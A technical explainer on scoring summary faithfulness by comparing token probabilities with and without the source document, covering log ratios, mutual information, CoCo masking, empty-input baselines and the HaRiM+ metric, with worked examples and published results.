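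Xie and colleagues averaged only over key tokens because they worried that conjunctions and other easy words, which have high probabilities, would dominate the average. After the subtraction, most of these words score near zero, so they dilute the average more than they dominate it. Using only key tokens also reduces this dilution, but the average can still hide an error. In one of their examples, the source reports that Tiger Woods practiced at Augusta on Monday, and the summary calls him "the American", which the source does not support. The differences are 0.63 for "Monday", 0.41 for "Augusta" and 0.03 for "American". Their average is 0.36, which is fairly high despite the error. Finding the error requires the token scores, where "American" is the lowest of the three but still slightly positive.

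### How log ratios add up

The unweighted log ratios have a property that the differences lack: their sum depends only on the probabilities of the whole summary. The conditional probability of a summary y, given the source x, is the product of all the pₜ, and its unconditional probability is the product of all the qₜ. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so:

Σ log(pₜ / qₜ) = log [p(y | x) / p(y)]

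Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p(x) gives:

log [p(y | x) / p(y)] = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

The expression on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the source and the summary. It compares the probability of the two texts occurring together with what that probability would be if they were independent. It is zero if the two probabilities are equal, and positive if the texts occur together more often than they would by chance.

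The log ratios of a word's tokens add up to the log ratio of the whole word. Differences don't add up this way, so their sum depends on how the model splits words into tokens. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.25 with the source and 0.01 without it. As a single token, it has a difference of 0.24 and a log ratio of 3.22. If the model instead splits the word into two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 with the source and 0.1 without it, the word's probabilities stay the same and the two log ratios still add up to 3.22, but the two differences add up to 0.80.

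Averaging the log ratios divides the mutual information by the number of tokens, which keeps long summaries from scoring higher just because of their length. Once the log ratios are weighted, their sum no longer equals the mutual information. In FFLM, Jia and colleagues multiplied each log ratio by e raised to the power pₜ, a factor between 1 and 2.72 that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. Other scores use different weights, and one multiplies the gap by a measure of the summarizer's confidence.

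The identity also requires the unconditional probability to be an average over all possible sources, each weighted by its probability given the summary so far. In a footnote, van der Poel and colleagues wrote this as an unweighted sum, which could exceed 1. The weights also explain why a word's score depends on its position. A piece of information mainly raises the score of the first token that reveals it. After "A fire closed Mina Kaur's", most of the weight is on reports about small businesses, so "bakery" is fairly easy to predict even without the source. If the summary names Kaur again later, her name is already in the unconditional model's context, so the second mention gets a low score.

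Researchers used mutual information in this way for chatbots before they used it for summaries. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) aimed to stop chatbots from answering almost everything with "I don't know". When the input was "How old are you?", that reply had a higher average log probability (−0.79) than "Twenty-five" (−1.64). Subtracting each reply's unconditional log probability removes the advantage of stock phrases. Later, *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (2023) used a version of the measure to judge whether a chatbot's reply is faithful to a document, given the conversation so far.

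### The gain in the source's probability

Bayes' rule relates the probability of the summary given the source to the probability of the source given the summary:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x)

Dividing both sides by p(y) and taking logarithms gives:

log [p(y | x) / p(y)] = log p(x | y) − log p(x)

The sum of the log ratios equals the increase in the source's log probability once the summary is known. A summary scores well if reading it makes the source easier to guess.

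*Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon, 2021) computes this gain directly. It uses GPT-2 to measure the information in a document, which is the document's negative log probability, first alone and then with the summary in front of it. In the paper's example, a news report about a gray whale's record migration contains 580 units of information. A good summary reduces this to 482, a gain of 98. A nonsensical summary written with words from the report, in which a humpback tells mammals that Baja was once a website, reduces it to 540, a gain of 40. Even a completely false summary can therefore make the source easier to predict by using its vocabulary.

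The gain measures how much a summary reveals about its source as well as whether it is faithful. "There was a fire" is a faithful summary of the bakery report, but it would help a reader guess little of the report. A low gain may therefore mean that a summary is vague rather than wrong. Across the systems in SummEval, the gain had a Kendall correlation of 0.66 with the experts' ratings of relevance and 0.63 with their ratings of consistency.

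Bayes' rule also clarifies what happens to fluency. For a given source, p(x) is the same for every summary, so the full sum ranks summaries only by p(x | y). How natural the summary itself sounds no longer matters. Li, Galley and colleagues subtracted only a fraction λ of the unconditional log probability and showed that this amounts to ranking replies by a weighted mean:

(1 − λ) × log p(y | x) + λ × log p(x | y)

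With λ = 1, the first term disappears. In theory, a smaller λ should protect fluency, but their chatbot still chose ungrammatical replies. They fixed this by applying the penalty only to the first few words. A detector only scores existing text, but it has the same bias toward clumsy wording, because a low unconditional probability raises the score unless the conditional probability falls as much.

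The two sides of the equation are equal only if all the probabilities come from one consistent model of sources and summaries, a condition real language models don't meet. FFLM scores both the summary given the source and the source given the summary. On five annotated collections, Jia and colleagues found Pearson correlations of only 0.28 to 0.45 between the two scores. Some of the mismatch comes from FFLM's weights and from averaging over texts of different lengths, but the two directions are clearly not interchangeable in practice.

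### When a model scores its own text

Suppose that a summarizer samples each token from its conditional distribution and that a detector uses the same model to score it. Every token v in the vocabulary then appears with its conditional probability, so the expected log ratio at position t is:

Σ p(v | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) × log [p(v | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) / p(v | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)], summed over all tokens v

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the conditional distribution from the unconditional one, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is never negative. To see why, write p and q for the two probabilities of each token and use the fact that log z is never greater than z − 1:

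Σ p × log(q / p) ≤ Σ p × (q / p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0

The divergence is the negative of the sum on the left, so it is at least zero. It is zero only if the source changes none of the word probabilities.

This argument holds whether or not the text is faithful. For example, a poor summarizer given the bakery report might assign a probability of 0.8 to "Monday", the wrong day, and 0.2 to "Tuesday", the right one. Without the source, it assigns 0.5 to each. It would write the wrong day four times out of five. The log ratio is 0.47 for the wrong day and −0.92 for the right one, so the expected log ratio is 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × (−0.92) = 0.19, which is still positive.

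If a model instead samples from the unconditional distribution, without the source, the same argument shows that the expected log ratio is zero or negative. The log ratio is therefore well suited to detecting whether a model used the source at all, but it cannot be used to determine whether the model used the source correctly.

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) uses the same divergence, under the name "persuasion score", to measure how strongly a piece of text in the prompt changes a model's answers to a question. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) points out that this score shows how much the answers change but not in which direction. It proposes measuring movement toward a chosen target answer instead, most simply as the difference in that answer's probability with and without the text. For example,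 the researchers told a model that the official language of Brazil is French and measured how much more likely it became to answer "French". A hallucination detector does much the same with the summary's own token as the target, so its score shows movement toward that token but not whether the token is right.

The expected log ratio is guaranteed to be non-negative only if tokens are sampled at random from the model's probabilities with the source, and many summarizers use greedy decoding or beam search instead. Even with random sampling, single tokens can have negative log ratios. The expected difference can also be negative. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 with the source and 0.9 and 0.1 without it, the expected difference is 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.06, although the expected log ratio is 0.31.

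Tam and colleagues took models that had written unfaithful summaries of XSum articles and had each model score its own summaries and the other models' summaries against a faithful one. The models did worst on their own summaries, which is one reason to use a separate scoring model, as Xie and colleagues did.

### More likely does not mean supported

All these scores assume that the source supports any token it makes more likely. Xie and colleagues make the more cautious claim that text that relies on the source tends to be more consistent with it. In their example, a summarizer given an article about red maple leaves might write "green leaves" because that phrase was common in its training data. The comparison would detect the error because the article makes "green" less likely.

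The premise fails when the source makes a token more likely without supporting the statement, as with the false claim about Kaur. It can also fail with negation. The bakery report mentions that no one was hurt, which may well make "hurt" more likely in a summary that falsely claims someone was. Associations, such as the one between Tiger Woods and "American", have a similar effect.

The source makes nearly every word of a sentence copied from it much more likely, even when the sentence is misleading in the summary. For example, a copied sentence that begins with "he" may now follow a sentence about a different man. Tam and colleagues found that the language model BLOOM scored the faithful summary above an unfaithful one 72.4 percent of the time in general, but only 9.6 percent of the time when the unfaithful summary consisted of sentences copied from the article.

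A source can also support a token without making it more likely. If a model is already almost certain that the capital of France is Paris, an article that confirms this can barely raise the probability of "Paris". The correct "Paris" then gets a score near zero, just like an uninformative word such as "a".

Correct paraphrases can score below zero. If the bakery report always uses the word "fire", a summarizer that tends to copy will give "fire" a high probability in the summary too. It may then give "blaze" a lower probability with the source than without it, and a detector would flag this correct synonym just as it would flag a wrong weekday.

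## How the source is removed: separate models, empty inputs and masked documents

Every score of this kind subtracts a baseline, the probability of a word without the source. Summarizers normally have a source, so researchers must decide how to remove it. Filippova trained a second model that never received the source. Others run the summarizer on an empty document. Xie and colleagues hide parts of the document. The choice affects the score because the same word can be almost certain under one baseline and very unlikely under another.

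### The causal argument for subtracting

Xie and colleagues based their metric, CoCo (short for Counterfactual Consistency), on a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The graph contains the facts of an event, the source document, the summary and the language prior, which is the knowledge of wording a model acquires in training. The facts and the prior shape the document, which shapes the summary together with the prior.

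For faithfulness, only the arrow from document to summary matters. One could isolate it by switching off the prior and comparing the output with and without the document, but it is hard to switch off a summarizer's knowledge of language. Xie and colleagues therefore leave the prior on and switch off the document. Write Y(x, k) for the outcome with document x and prior k, and mark a factor with an asterisk when it is off:

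total effect = Y(x, k) − Y(x\*, k\*)

effect of the prior = Y(x\*, k) − Y(x\*, k\*)

effect of the source = total effect − effect of the prior = Y(x, k) − Y(x\*, k)

The term with both factors off cancels, so nobody has to measure it. This leaves the difference in outcome between an ordinary summarizer and one that has only its prior. If the outcome is a token's probability, this is the probability difference.

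This argument justifies the subtraction but doesn't define x\*. In a drug trial, "no treatment" means the patient doesn't take the drug, but the equivalent for a summarizer is less obvious.

The document itself can also cause errors. *Counterfactual Debiasing for Generating Factually Consistent Text Summaries* (Dong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an article about a cricket team that scored zero. An opposing player says that all the team had to do was "hit a wall to get one run", and an unfaithful summary reports that a boy "hit one run in his first match". The "one run" probably came from the quotation, so subtracting the language prior alone would not remove it. Dong and colleagues therefore split the document into important and irrelevant information and keep the irrelevant part in the baseline. This is a reason to hide only some of the document, even if an empty input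 worked perfectly.

### Computing CoCo

The calculation has four steps:

1. Pick the key tokens of the summary, such as nouns and verbs, with a part-of-speech tagger.
2. Find the content of the source that relates to each key token and replace it with mask symbols. All the masks go into a single masked document, x′.
3. Force-decode the summary twice with a separate scoring model, once from the full document and once from the masked one.
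4. For each key token, subtract the second probability from the first, then average:

CoCo = (1/n) × Σ [p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) − p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x′)], summed over the n key tokens

The other tokens stay in the summary as context, but their scores don't count. Users can also choose key tokens to suit the task, such as disease names in radiology reports.

*The Exploration of Knowledge-Preserving Prompts for Document Summarisation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a short example in which the source is "Biden is the president of the United States." If the summary is identical, the mask hides "Biden", "president" and "United States" in the source, and the score is 0.6046. If the summary names Obama instead, the source contains no "Obama" to hide, so "Biden" stays visible. "Obama" is about equally unlikely with the full source and the masked one, and the score drops to 0.1305.

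The second probability in CoCo is not truly unconditional, because the model still receives any source text left unmasked. A larger mask leaves less of this text.

### How much of the document to hide

Xie and colleagues tried four sizes, with BART as the scoring model. The table gives Pearson correlations with human judgments of consistency:

| What the mask hides | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | QAGS, XSum | SummEval |
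|---|---|---|---|
| The related token | 0.5579 | 0.1902 | 0.4267 |
| Five tokens centered on it | 0.5728 | 0.1871 | 0.4357 |
| Its sentence | 0.5884 | 0.2408 | 0.4204 |
| The whole document | 0.5527 | 0.1957 | 0.4118 |

Sentence masking scored higher than every rival metric in the paper on all three sets. The best rival scores were 0.4918, 0.2004 and 0.3802. On XSum, the other three mask sizes scored slightly below the best rival.

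Xie and colleagues suggest that a small mask lets the decoder infer the hidden words from their context. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021) reports an experiment that supports this. When BART summarized an article about a speech by the British prime minister, it gave "Cameron" a probability of 0.99 after "David". Showing BART little more than the word "minister" raised the probability of "Cameron" from 0.01 to 0.90. Yet when "minister" was masked in the full article, the probability stayed at 0.99 because the article contained other clues.

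Xie and colleagues suggest that the largest mask weakens the effect of the language prior and leads to near-zero scores for all tokens. If they mean the probabilities from the masked document, CoCo would become the average conditional probability of the key tokens, which may correlate well with human judgment on its own. The respectable 0.5527 therefore doesn't show that a fully masked document provides a useful baseline. The paper has no row for the conditional probability alone, which would have helped to settle this.

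The differences between mask sizes are also small. Sentence masking's correlation is higher than document masking's by 0.036 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.045 on XSum. Each QAGS set has fewer than 240 summaries, so a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.04 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.06 on XSum. Comparing two scores on the same summaries is more precise than these errors suggest, but Xie and colleagues report no significance test. On SummEval, where they used 1,200 abstractive summaries, sentence masking came third. Changing the scoring model mattered about as much as changing the mask. When PEGASUS, another summarizer, replaced BART, sentence masking's correlation on XSum fell from 0.2408 to 0.1983.

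### Is "American" an error?

In the example where a summary calls Tiger Woods "the American", CoCo scores "American" at 0.0251, compared with 0.4115 for "Augusta" and 0.6346 for "Monday". Xie and colleagues count "American" as inconsistent because the article doesn't establish his nationality.

But many readers know that Woods is American. Maynez and colleagues exempted anything that a reader could infer from the source, so the answer depends on how much general knowledge the reader may use. In *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023) accepted "USA" if the article mentioned New York, but not names that required knowledge "beyond general understanding". Their annotators judged only 59 names and quantities that appeared in summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles but not in the articles themselves. They considered 17 (29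 percent) inferable and 42 (71 percent) hallucinated.

Woods's nationality is a borderline case. A strict editor would call "American" unsupported, but most readers would find it harmless. CoCo's scores can't resolve this, because "Canadian" would probably get a low score too.

The low score may not mean that the word came from the language prior. "American" doesn't appear in the part of the article that Xie and colleagues quote, so the mask has no matching word to hide. If the mask hides only the matching words "Augusta" and "Monday", the name "Tiger Woods" remains in both versions. The model can infer his nationality equally well with or without the mask, so the difference in probability is near zero even if the name prompted the word. If the mask hides the whole sentence, it also hides the name. Xie and colleagues don't state which mask they used for this example.

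### The dispute over empty inputs

Xie and colleagues rejected using an empty document, seemingly the simplest way to remove the source, because summarizers don't encounter empty documents in training. They wrote that an empty input could put the model into an "ill-posed state", in which it gives almost zero probability to every token of the summary. They reported no measurements of this effect.

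Chae and colleagues also doubted that an encoder-decoder model can provide a proper unconditional distribution, because its decoder relies on the encoder's output, so they trained a separate language model on XSum. It has 45 million parameters to BART's 406 million, which makes the second pass faster. But a smaller model is usually worse at predicting text, so some of the gap between the two probabilities may come from model size rather than from the source.

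Xu and Durrett ran BART summarizers on empty inputs and found that this worked well. They compared next-token predictions from three setups: a summarizer with the article, the same summarizer without it, and the original BART language model, which had no training in summarization. For 17.6 percent of the tokens in XSum summaries, both models without the article came close to the full summarizer's predictions. Many of these tokens were function words or parts of fixed phrases, such as "Nations" after "United". An empty input therefore doesn't reduce every token's probability to near zero.

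But the two models without the article sometimes disagreed completely. These are their top predictions for three CNN/DailyMail summaries:

| Summary so far | Language model | Summarizer, empty input | Summarizer with article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danny Welbeck was named man of the | match (0.99) | year (0.99) | match (0.99) |
| Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie | Jenner (0.99) | Min, probably for Minogue (0.99) | Jenner (0.80) |
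| Some 1,200 of the Reagan's crew will be executing what the | Navy (0.78) | president (0.96) | Navy (0.97) |

The probability difference for "match" is 0 when the language model is the baseline and at least 0.98 when the empty-input summarizer is. For "Jenner", the differences are −0.19 and at least 0.79, respectively. The article names Kylie Jenner, so a detector that used the language model as its baseline would flag a name that the source supports.

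Xu and Durrett suspect the language model had memorized some of the articles and their summaries. They found 4.46 percent of the CNN/DailyMail test examples in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages of the kind used to train language models. A language model that has memorized an article can still use its content when the article is not in the input.

Such stark disagreements are uncommon. The language model matched the full summarizer when the empty-input summarizer did not for 2.5 percent of tokens on XSum, and more often on CNN/DailyMail. A fairer comparison is with a BART model trained to write summaries from an empty input, which had the same top prediction as the empty-input summarizer 55 percent of the time. Xu and Durrett considered this high, though the two models still differed in almost half of the cases.

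### Why a correlation of .997 doesn't settle it

In *HaRiM+*, Son and colleagues (2022) tested the two baselines in a metric that also takes the summarizer's confidence into account. They computed the metric once with a separate language model and once with a summarizer given an empty input. The final scores from the two versions had a correlation of .997.

This looks like strong evidence that the two baselines are interchangeable, but both versions of the score contain the same conditional probabilities. Suppose that each final score is a sum of two parts. Call the shared part C, and call the parts that come from the two baselines A and B. If A, B and C are all unrelated, and A and B vary equally, then:

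correlation between (C + A) and (C + B) = variance of C / (variance of C + variance of A)

The result is .997 if A's variance is 0.3 percent of C's, so that A's standard deviation is about one-eighteenth of C's. The final scores would then agree almost perfectly even if the two baselines had nothing in common. The real formula is more complicated, but an appendix to the paper confirms that the score depends heavily on the conditional probability.

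Averaging can also hide differences between baselines, because one may be higher for some tokens and lower for others. Correlation doesn't reflect constant gaps either, so it would still be 1 if one baseline lowered every final score by the same amount.

The test shows that users of this metric can do without a second model. It provides much less evidence about CoCo or the log ratio, which depend more directly on the baseline. Testing those would require comparing the unconditional probabilities token by token, as Xu and Durrett did.

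### Is masked text too unnatural?

Dong and colleagues argue that mask symbols avoid the mismatch between training and use, because most Transformer language models were pre-trained on masked text. *CoP* (She, Geng and colleagues, 2022) disagrees, arguing that a masked document is not fluent, so the probability computed with it reflects the effect of the unnatural text as well as the missing information. The paper adds that it is hard to decide which words to mask.

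Their direct evidence is two examples. One summary, about the search for a missing man, repeats the location "in the republic of Ireland" twice in a row. It is clumsy but consistent with its source, and its CoCo score is −4.45. In the other, Uganda goes out of the Africa Cup of Nations after a goalless draw "by Uganda". This summary is inconsistent with its source but scores higher, at −2.87. An average of probability differences can't be lower than −1, so She and colleagues must have used a different version or scale. The second example also has a simpler explanation. "Uganda" appears in the source, so masking it there would make the word less likely in the summary, even where the summary uses it wrongly.

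Xu and Durrett provide some evidence that unnatural text does little harm. They compared several methods for finding the parts of an article that BART relies on. They tested the methods by masking or displaying single tokens, which makes the text unnatural, and by removing or displaying whole sentences, which keeps it grammatical. The two kinds of test gave similar results. However, they did not test CoCo, and the unnatural inputs may still have shifted individual probabilities.

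Dong and colleagues choose which words to mask anew for every token of the summary, hiding the parts of the document that the decoder attends to most at that step. They also train a second decoder to rely less on those parts, and use its probabilities as another baseline. They aimed to write better summaries rather than to detect errors. On XSum, the combined system raised PEGASUS's score on QAFactEval, a consistency metric, from 41.49 to 43.15, but its FactCC score fell from 25.29 to 24.43. On CNN/DailyMail, both scores rose. Because the system combines several changes, these results don't show whether choosing masks by attention helps.

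### Does masking reward copying?

CoCo masks source content that relates to the summary's key words, which can favor summaries that reuse the source's vocabulary. Suppose a report says "fire" throughout and CoCo masks only exact matches. If the summary also says "fire", masking the word in the source lowers its probability in the summary, so it gets a high score. If the summary says "blaze", CoCo finds no match and leaves "fire" in the source. The probability of "blaze" then barely changes, so the correct synonym scores near zero, as an invented word would. Larger masks reduce the problem, since a match on another key word may hide the same sentence. An empty input avoids this bias because it removes the whole source, whichever word the summary uses.

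Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to make GPT-2's summaries more faithful. They took a fact from the human-written summary and put it in front of the article before GPT-2 summarized it. This raised ROUGE-1, which measures the words shared with the human summary, from 25.07 to 62.38 on CNN/DailyMail and from 23.77 to 45.69 on XSum. But the CoCo scores fell. With only nouns as key words, they dropped from 0.0264 to 0.0179 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.0086 to 0.0074 on XSum.

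Chen and colleagues blame copying, because the original GPT-2 summaries reused more of the article's exact words. In one example, the human-written summary said that Google had hired the creator of the web forum 4chan. GPT-2 incorrectly wrote that Google had appointed Chris Poole "as its new administrator of 4chan". CoCo still scored this sentence above both the human summary and the version with the added fact.

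The example is convincing, but the averages are weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues had no human ratings of faithfulness and treated similarity to the human summary as a sign of faithfulness. Similarity is a poor guide on XSum because most of its human-written summaries contain unsupported content. A fact taken from such a summary may be missing from the article, and a low CoCo score would then be correct. Their objection is stronger on CNN/DailyMail, where the human summaries stay closer to the article.

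### A baseline that knows the topic

The topic keywords of Chae and colleagues offer an alternative to removing the source completely. They add a short description of the topic, d, to both terms of van der Poel and colleagues' decoding rule:

score(yₜ) = log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, d) − λ × uₜ × log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, d)

Here uₜ is the entropy switch and λ sets the size of the penalty. The description consists of three keywords, which a program extracts from the article, and the phrase "that is to say". Chae and colleagues call the score domain-conditional pointwise mutual information. It measures how much the article's details add to what the topic alone would suggest.

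They also tried other descriptions. These are the results for BART on XSum:

| Topic description | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None (van der Poel and colleagues' rule) | 60.09 | 35.90 |
| Random words from the article | 60.47 | 35.82 |
| Three keywords | 60.78 | 35.81 |
| Random sentence from the article | 60.57 | 35.83 |
| First sentence of the article | 61.45 | 35.52 |

The keywords raised BART's AlignScore by less than one point. With PEGASUS, the gain over ordinary beam search was even smaller, from 59.28 to 59.40. Chae and colleagues call the improvements modest.

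It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing the topic. Random words from the article provide more than half of the improvement over the rule without a description, though they may also carry some information about the topic. The summarizer receives the description too, so the extra text may help by drawing its attention to parts of the article, regardless of any effect on the baseline.

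Chae and colleagues checked 500 of the new summaries by hand, looking for errors only in those with an AlignScore of 0.5 or lower, and found errors in 232. In 120 of these, the keywords did not reflect the article's topic. For example, the keywords for an article about a football manager who wanted new players were "bia", "falkirk" and "bi", from the names of a player and his club. These did not make transfer vocabulary more likely in the baseline, and the summary included an invented "January transfer window". Another 57 summaries had errors in numbers, names or statistics even though the keywords suited the topic.

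Keywords can also penalize words that the source supports. One article was about Claire, a paralyzed woman training for a marathon, and "claire" was one of the keywords. Ordinary beam search had invented a surname for her, "Gwynne". The new rule removed both names, and the summary instead said that "a paralysed equestrian rider" was trying to become the first person in the world to walk unaided, which was also inaccurate.

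A detector with this baseline would have the same weakness. If the baseline already contains a name, adding the rest of the article can make that name only slightly more likely, so a correct use of it may score near zero. Chae and colleagues used their baseline only to write summaries and did not test it as a detector against human judgments.

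## Weighting the gap by the summarizer's own confidence

Whichever baseline a detector uses, a gap near zero can have two causes. The summarizer may give a harmless word a probability close to one with or without the source, or it may give an invented name a very low probability in both cases. In *HaRiM+*, Son and colleagues tried to separate these cases by multiplying the gap by a measure of the summarizer's uncertainty. They took the formula from machine translation, where it had been used as a training penalty.

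### A training penalty for translation models

Translation models sometimes write fluent sentences that skip or replace part of the source sentence. Miao, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation*, blamed decoders that rely too much on the words they have already written and too little on the source. Such a translator behaves like a plain language model. To measure how far this has gone, they defined a margin for each token:

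Δₜ = pₜ − qₜ

Here pₜ is the translator's probability for the token, and qₜ is the probability from a language model that is not given the source sentence. The margin is the same as the probability difference. Miao and colleagues trained the language model alongside the translator, with shared word vectors and a shared output layer, so that the language model would match the translator's own language modeling as closely as possible.

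Ordinary training minimizes the negative log probability of each correct token. Miao and colleagues added a penalty for small margins:

loss = Σ [−log pₜ + λ × (1 − pₜ) × M(Δₜ)]

M is a function that falls as the margin rises, most simply (1 − Δₜ)/2, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (5 or 8 in the experiments). The factor 1 − pₜ is included because a small margin is often harmless. An article such as "the" may follow from the grammar of the sentence, so the translator and the language model both predict it well. Suppose two tokens have a margin of 0.05, one with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, the other with 0.10 and 0.05. With the simple version of M, the first token's penalty is 0.02 and the second's is 0.43 (before multiplying by λ).

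On Chinese-to-English translation, the margin penalty helped only when it included this factor. Removing the factor lowered the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 26.94 to 25.85, about the same as the 25.90 of a translator trained alongside the language model with no margin penalty.

Miao and colleagues also used the margin to find bad training pairs. If at least 30 or 40 percent of the tokens in a translation had a negative margin, they excluded the pair from the loss. One such pair matched a Chinese sentence about twins with different characters to an English question about how somebody's mother kept the peace between two men. This filter is almost the same as Filippova's score for noisy biographies, except that it doesn't require the model's top prediction to be wrong.

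With both the penalty and the filter, BLEU rose by 1.36 points for English to German, 1.50 for Chinese to English and 0.63 for English to French. More than half of the German gain came from training the language model alongside the translator. In a human evaluation of 100 Chinese sentences, the average rating for adequacy, or how well the translation conveys the source, rose from 4.04 to 4.41 out of 5. Joint training alone raised it only to 4.12, so most of the gain in adequacy came from the margin.

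Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization*, applied the penalty to summarizers to address cases where a model writes the common phrase "score the winner" although the article calls for "score the second highest". They also trained the model on questions about the article, so the overall improvement in their summaries can't be credited to the penalty alone.

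### From training penalty to risk score

Son and colleagues applied the penalty to finished summaries. Their score, HaRiM (short for hallucination risk measurement), is an average over the m tokens of a summary:

HaRiM = (1/m) × Σ (1 − pₜ) × [1 − (pₜ − qₜ)]

High values mean high risk, and each token contributes between 0 and 2. The formula is nearly the same as in training, where the text is assumed to be correct and a low probability is treated as the model's error. Detection instead uses the model to evaluate the text, so a low probability is treated as evidence against the text.

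These are the scores for the five invented tokens from the report on the fire at Mina Kaur's bakery:

| Token | With source | Without source | Difference | HaRiM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" (correct day) | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| "a" (harmless article) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Monday" (wrong day) | 0.02 | 0.16 | −0.14 | 1.12 |
| "Hollis" (invented surname) | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
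| "Kaur" (in the false claim that the fire injured her) | 0.30 | 0.0003 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The plain difference is nearly the same for "a" and "Hollis", but HaRiM scores "a" low and "Hollis" high because the summarizer gives "a" a probability close to 1 and "Hollis" a probability close to 0. "Monday" scores slightly higher than "Hollis" because the source made "Monday" less likely.

"Kaur" gets a middling 0.49. Like the plain difference, and unlike the log ratio, HaRiM gives it a higher risk score than the correct "Tuesday". But the score would be the same if the summary had used her name correctly with the same two probabilities, because the formula doesn't account for what the sentence claims about her.

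Multiplying out the formula shows where the separation comes from. For a single token:

(1 − pₜ) × (1 − pₜ + qₜ) = (1 − pₜ)² + qₜ × (1 − pₜ)

The first term depends only on the conditional probability. The unconditional probability affects only the second term, which is small for rare words (0.0001 for "Hollis") and for words the summarizer gives a high probability with the source (0.045 for "a"). The second term matters more for "Monday", where it adds 0.16. HaRiM's scores for "a" and "Hollis" therefore differ almost entirely because of their conditional probabilities, and a score that left out the unconditional probability could also separate them.

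HaRiM also shares the weakness of such scores. If the summarizer gives the correct synonym "blaze" a probability of 0.05 with the source and 0.06 without it, its value is 0.96, nearly as high as for the invented surname.

### Adding the log probability

The final metric, HaRiM+, adds the average log probability of the summary and subtracts HaRiM with a weight of 7:

HaRiM+ = (1/m) × Σ log pₜ − 7 × HaRiM

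Higher values now indicate better summaries. The first term is BARTScore, if BART is the scoring model. Adding it restores the combination that Miao and colleagues used in training, with the sign reversed. It also suits the metric's wider purpose of rating fluency, coherence and relevance as well as consistency, which a hallucination score alone isn't meant to do. The logarithm also makes the metric more sensitive to very unlikely tokens. When a token's probability drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, HaRiM barely changes, but the log probability falls by 4.6.

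For the bakery tokens, the parts add up as follows:

| Token | Log probability | −7 × HaRiM | HaRiM+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| "Tuesday" | −0.4 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| "Kaur" | −1.2 | −3.4 | −4.6 |
| "Monday" | −3.9 | −7.8 | −11.7 |
| "Hollis" | −8.5 | −7.0 | −15.5 |

HaRiM+ ranks the five tokens in the same order as the log probability alone. Removing the unconditional probability from the formula would raise the score of "Monday" by 1.1 and leave both names almost unchanged.

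The public code for the metric, NCSOFT's *harim plus*, differs slightly from the printed formula. (NCSOFT is a South Korean game company.) The code keeps the division by 2 from Miao and colleagues' simple function M and adds a constant:

score = (1/m) × Σ log pₜ + 7 − 3.5 × HaRiM

The constant explains why published HaRiM+ scores are often positive, although the printed formula can't exceed zero. It doesn't affect how summaries rank, but halving the weight does, because the unconditional probability then counts for less relative to the log probability.

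### Almost the same results as BARTScore

Son and colleagues compared HaRiM+ with BARTScore using the same scoring model for both. These are the Kendall correlations with human judgments:

| Test set | HaRiM+ | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|
| FRANK, CNN/DailyMail | 0.424 | 0.413 |
| QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | 0.478 | 0.470 |
| FRANK, XSum | 0.136 | 0.137 |

The gains are about 0.01 on CNN/DailyMail and zero on XSum. A gap of 0.008 on the 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries in QAGS could easily be due to chance. Similar results are expected because BARTScore is one of the formula's two terms, and the other also depends mostly on the conditional probability.

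A baseline ought to help most on XSum, since summarizers trained on it have learned to add plausible details. The scoring model may be part of the problem. NCSOFT warns users of its code not to choose scoring models trained on noisy collections such as XSum, and the default is a version of BART trained on CNN/DailyMail. Summaries in that collection are long and stay close to the article's wording, so the model may assign a low probability to a heavily reworded one-sentence summary even when every word is right.

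HaRiM+ brought no significant average gain in machine translation either, although the margin comes from that field. According to its documentation, the score works on translations but no better than BARTScore. A penalty that improves a model in training does not necessarily add information when used to grade text, because in training it changes the model's probabilities, while a detector uses them unchanged.

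### Higher scores for the scoring model's own text

In one comparison by Son and colleagues, the scoring model gave its own summary a HaRiM+ score of 3.70 and the human-written reference 1.72. The reference may deserve a somewhat lower score if it includes details that the article lacks. But the formula would produce this kind of gap even between two equally faithful summaries.

A summarizer writes the words to which it gives high probabilities, and these words also get low risk scores, because HaRiM always falls as the conditional probability rises for a fixed unconditional probability. Suppose a summary could correctly say that the bakery "closed" or "shut". The summarizer gives "closed" a probability of 0.60 with the source and 0.20 without it, and "shut" 0.10 and 0.05. HaRiM is then 0.24 for "closed" and 0.86 for "shut". A person who writes "shut" gets a risk score more than three times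 as high because of a choice of style.

Subtracting the baseline removes the advantage of words that are common everywhere, but not that of words this model would choose when it reads this source.

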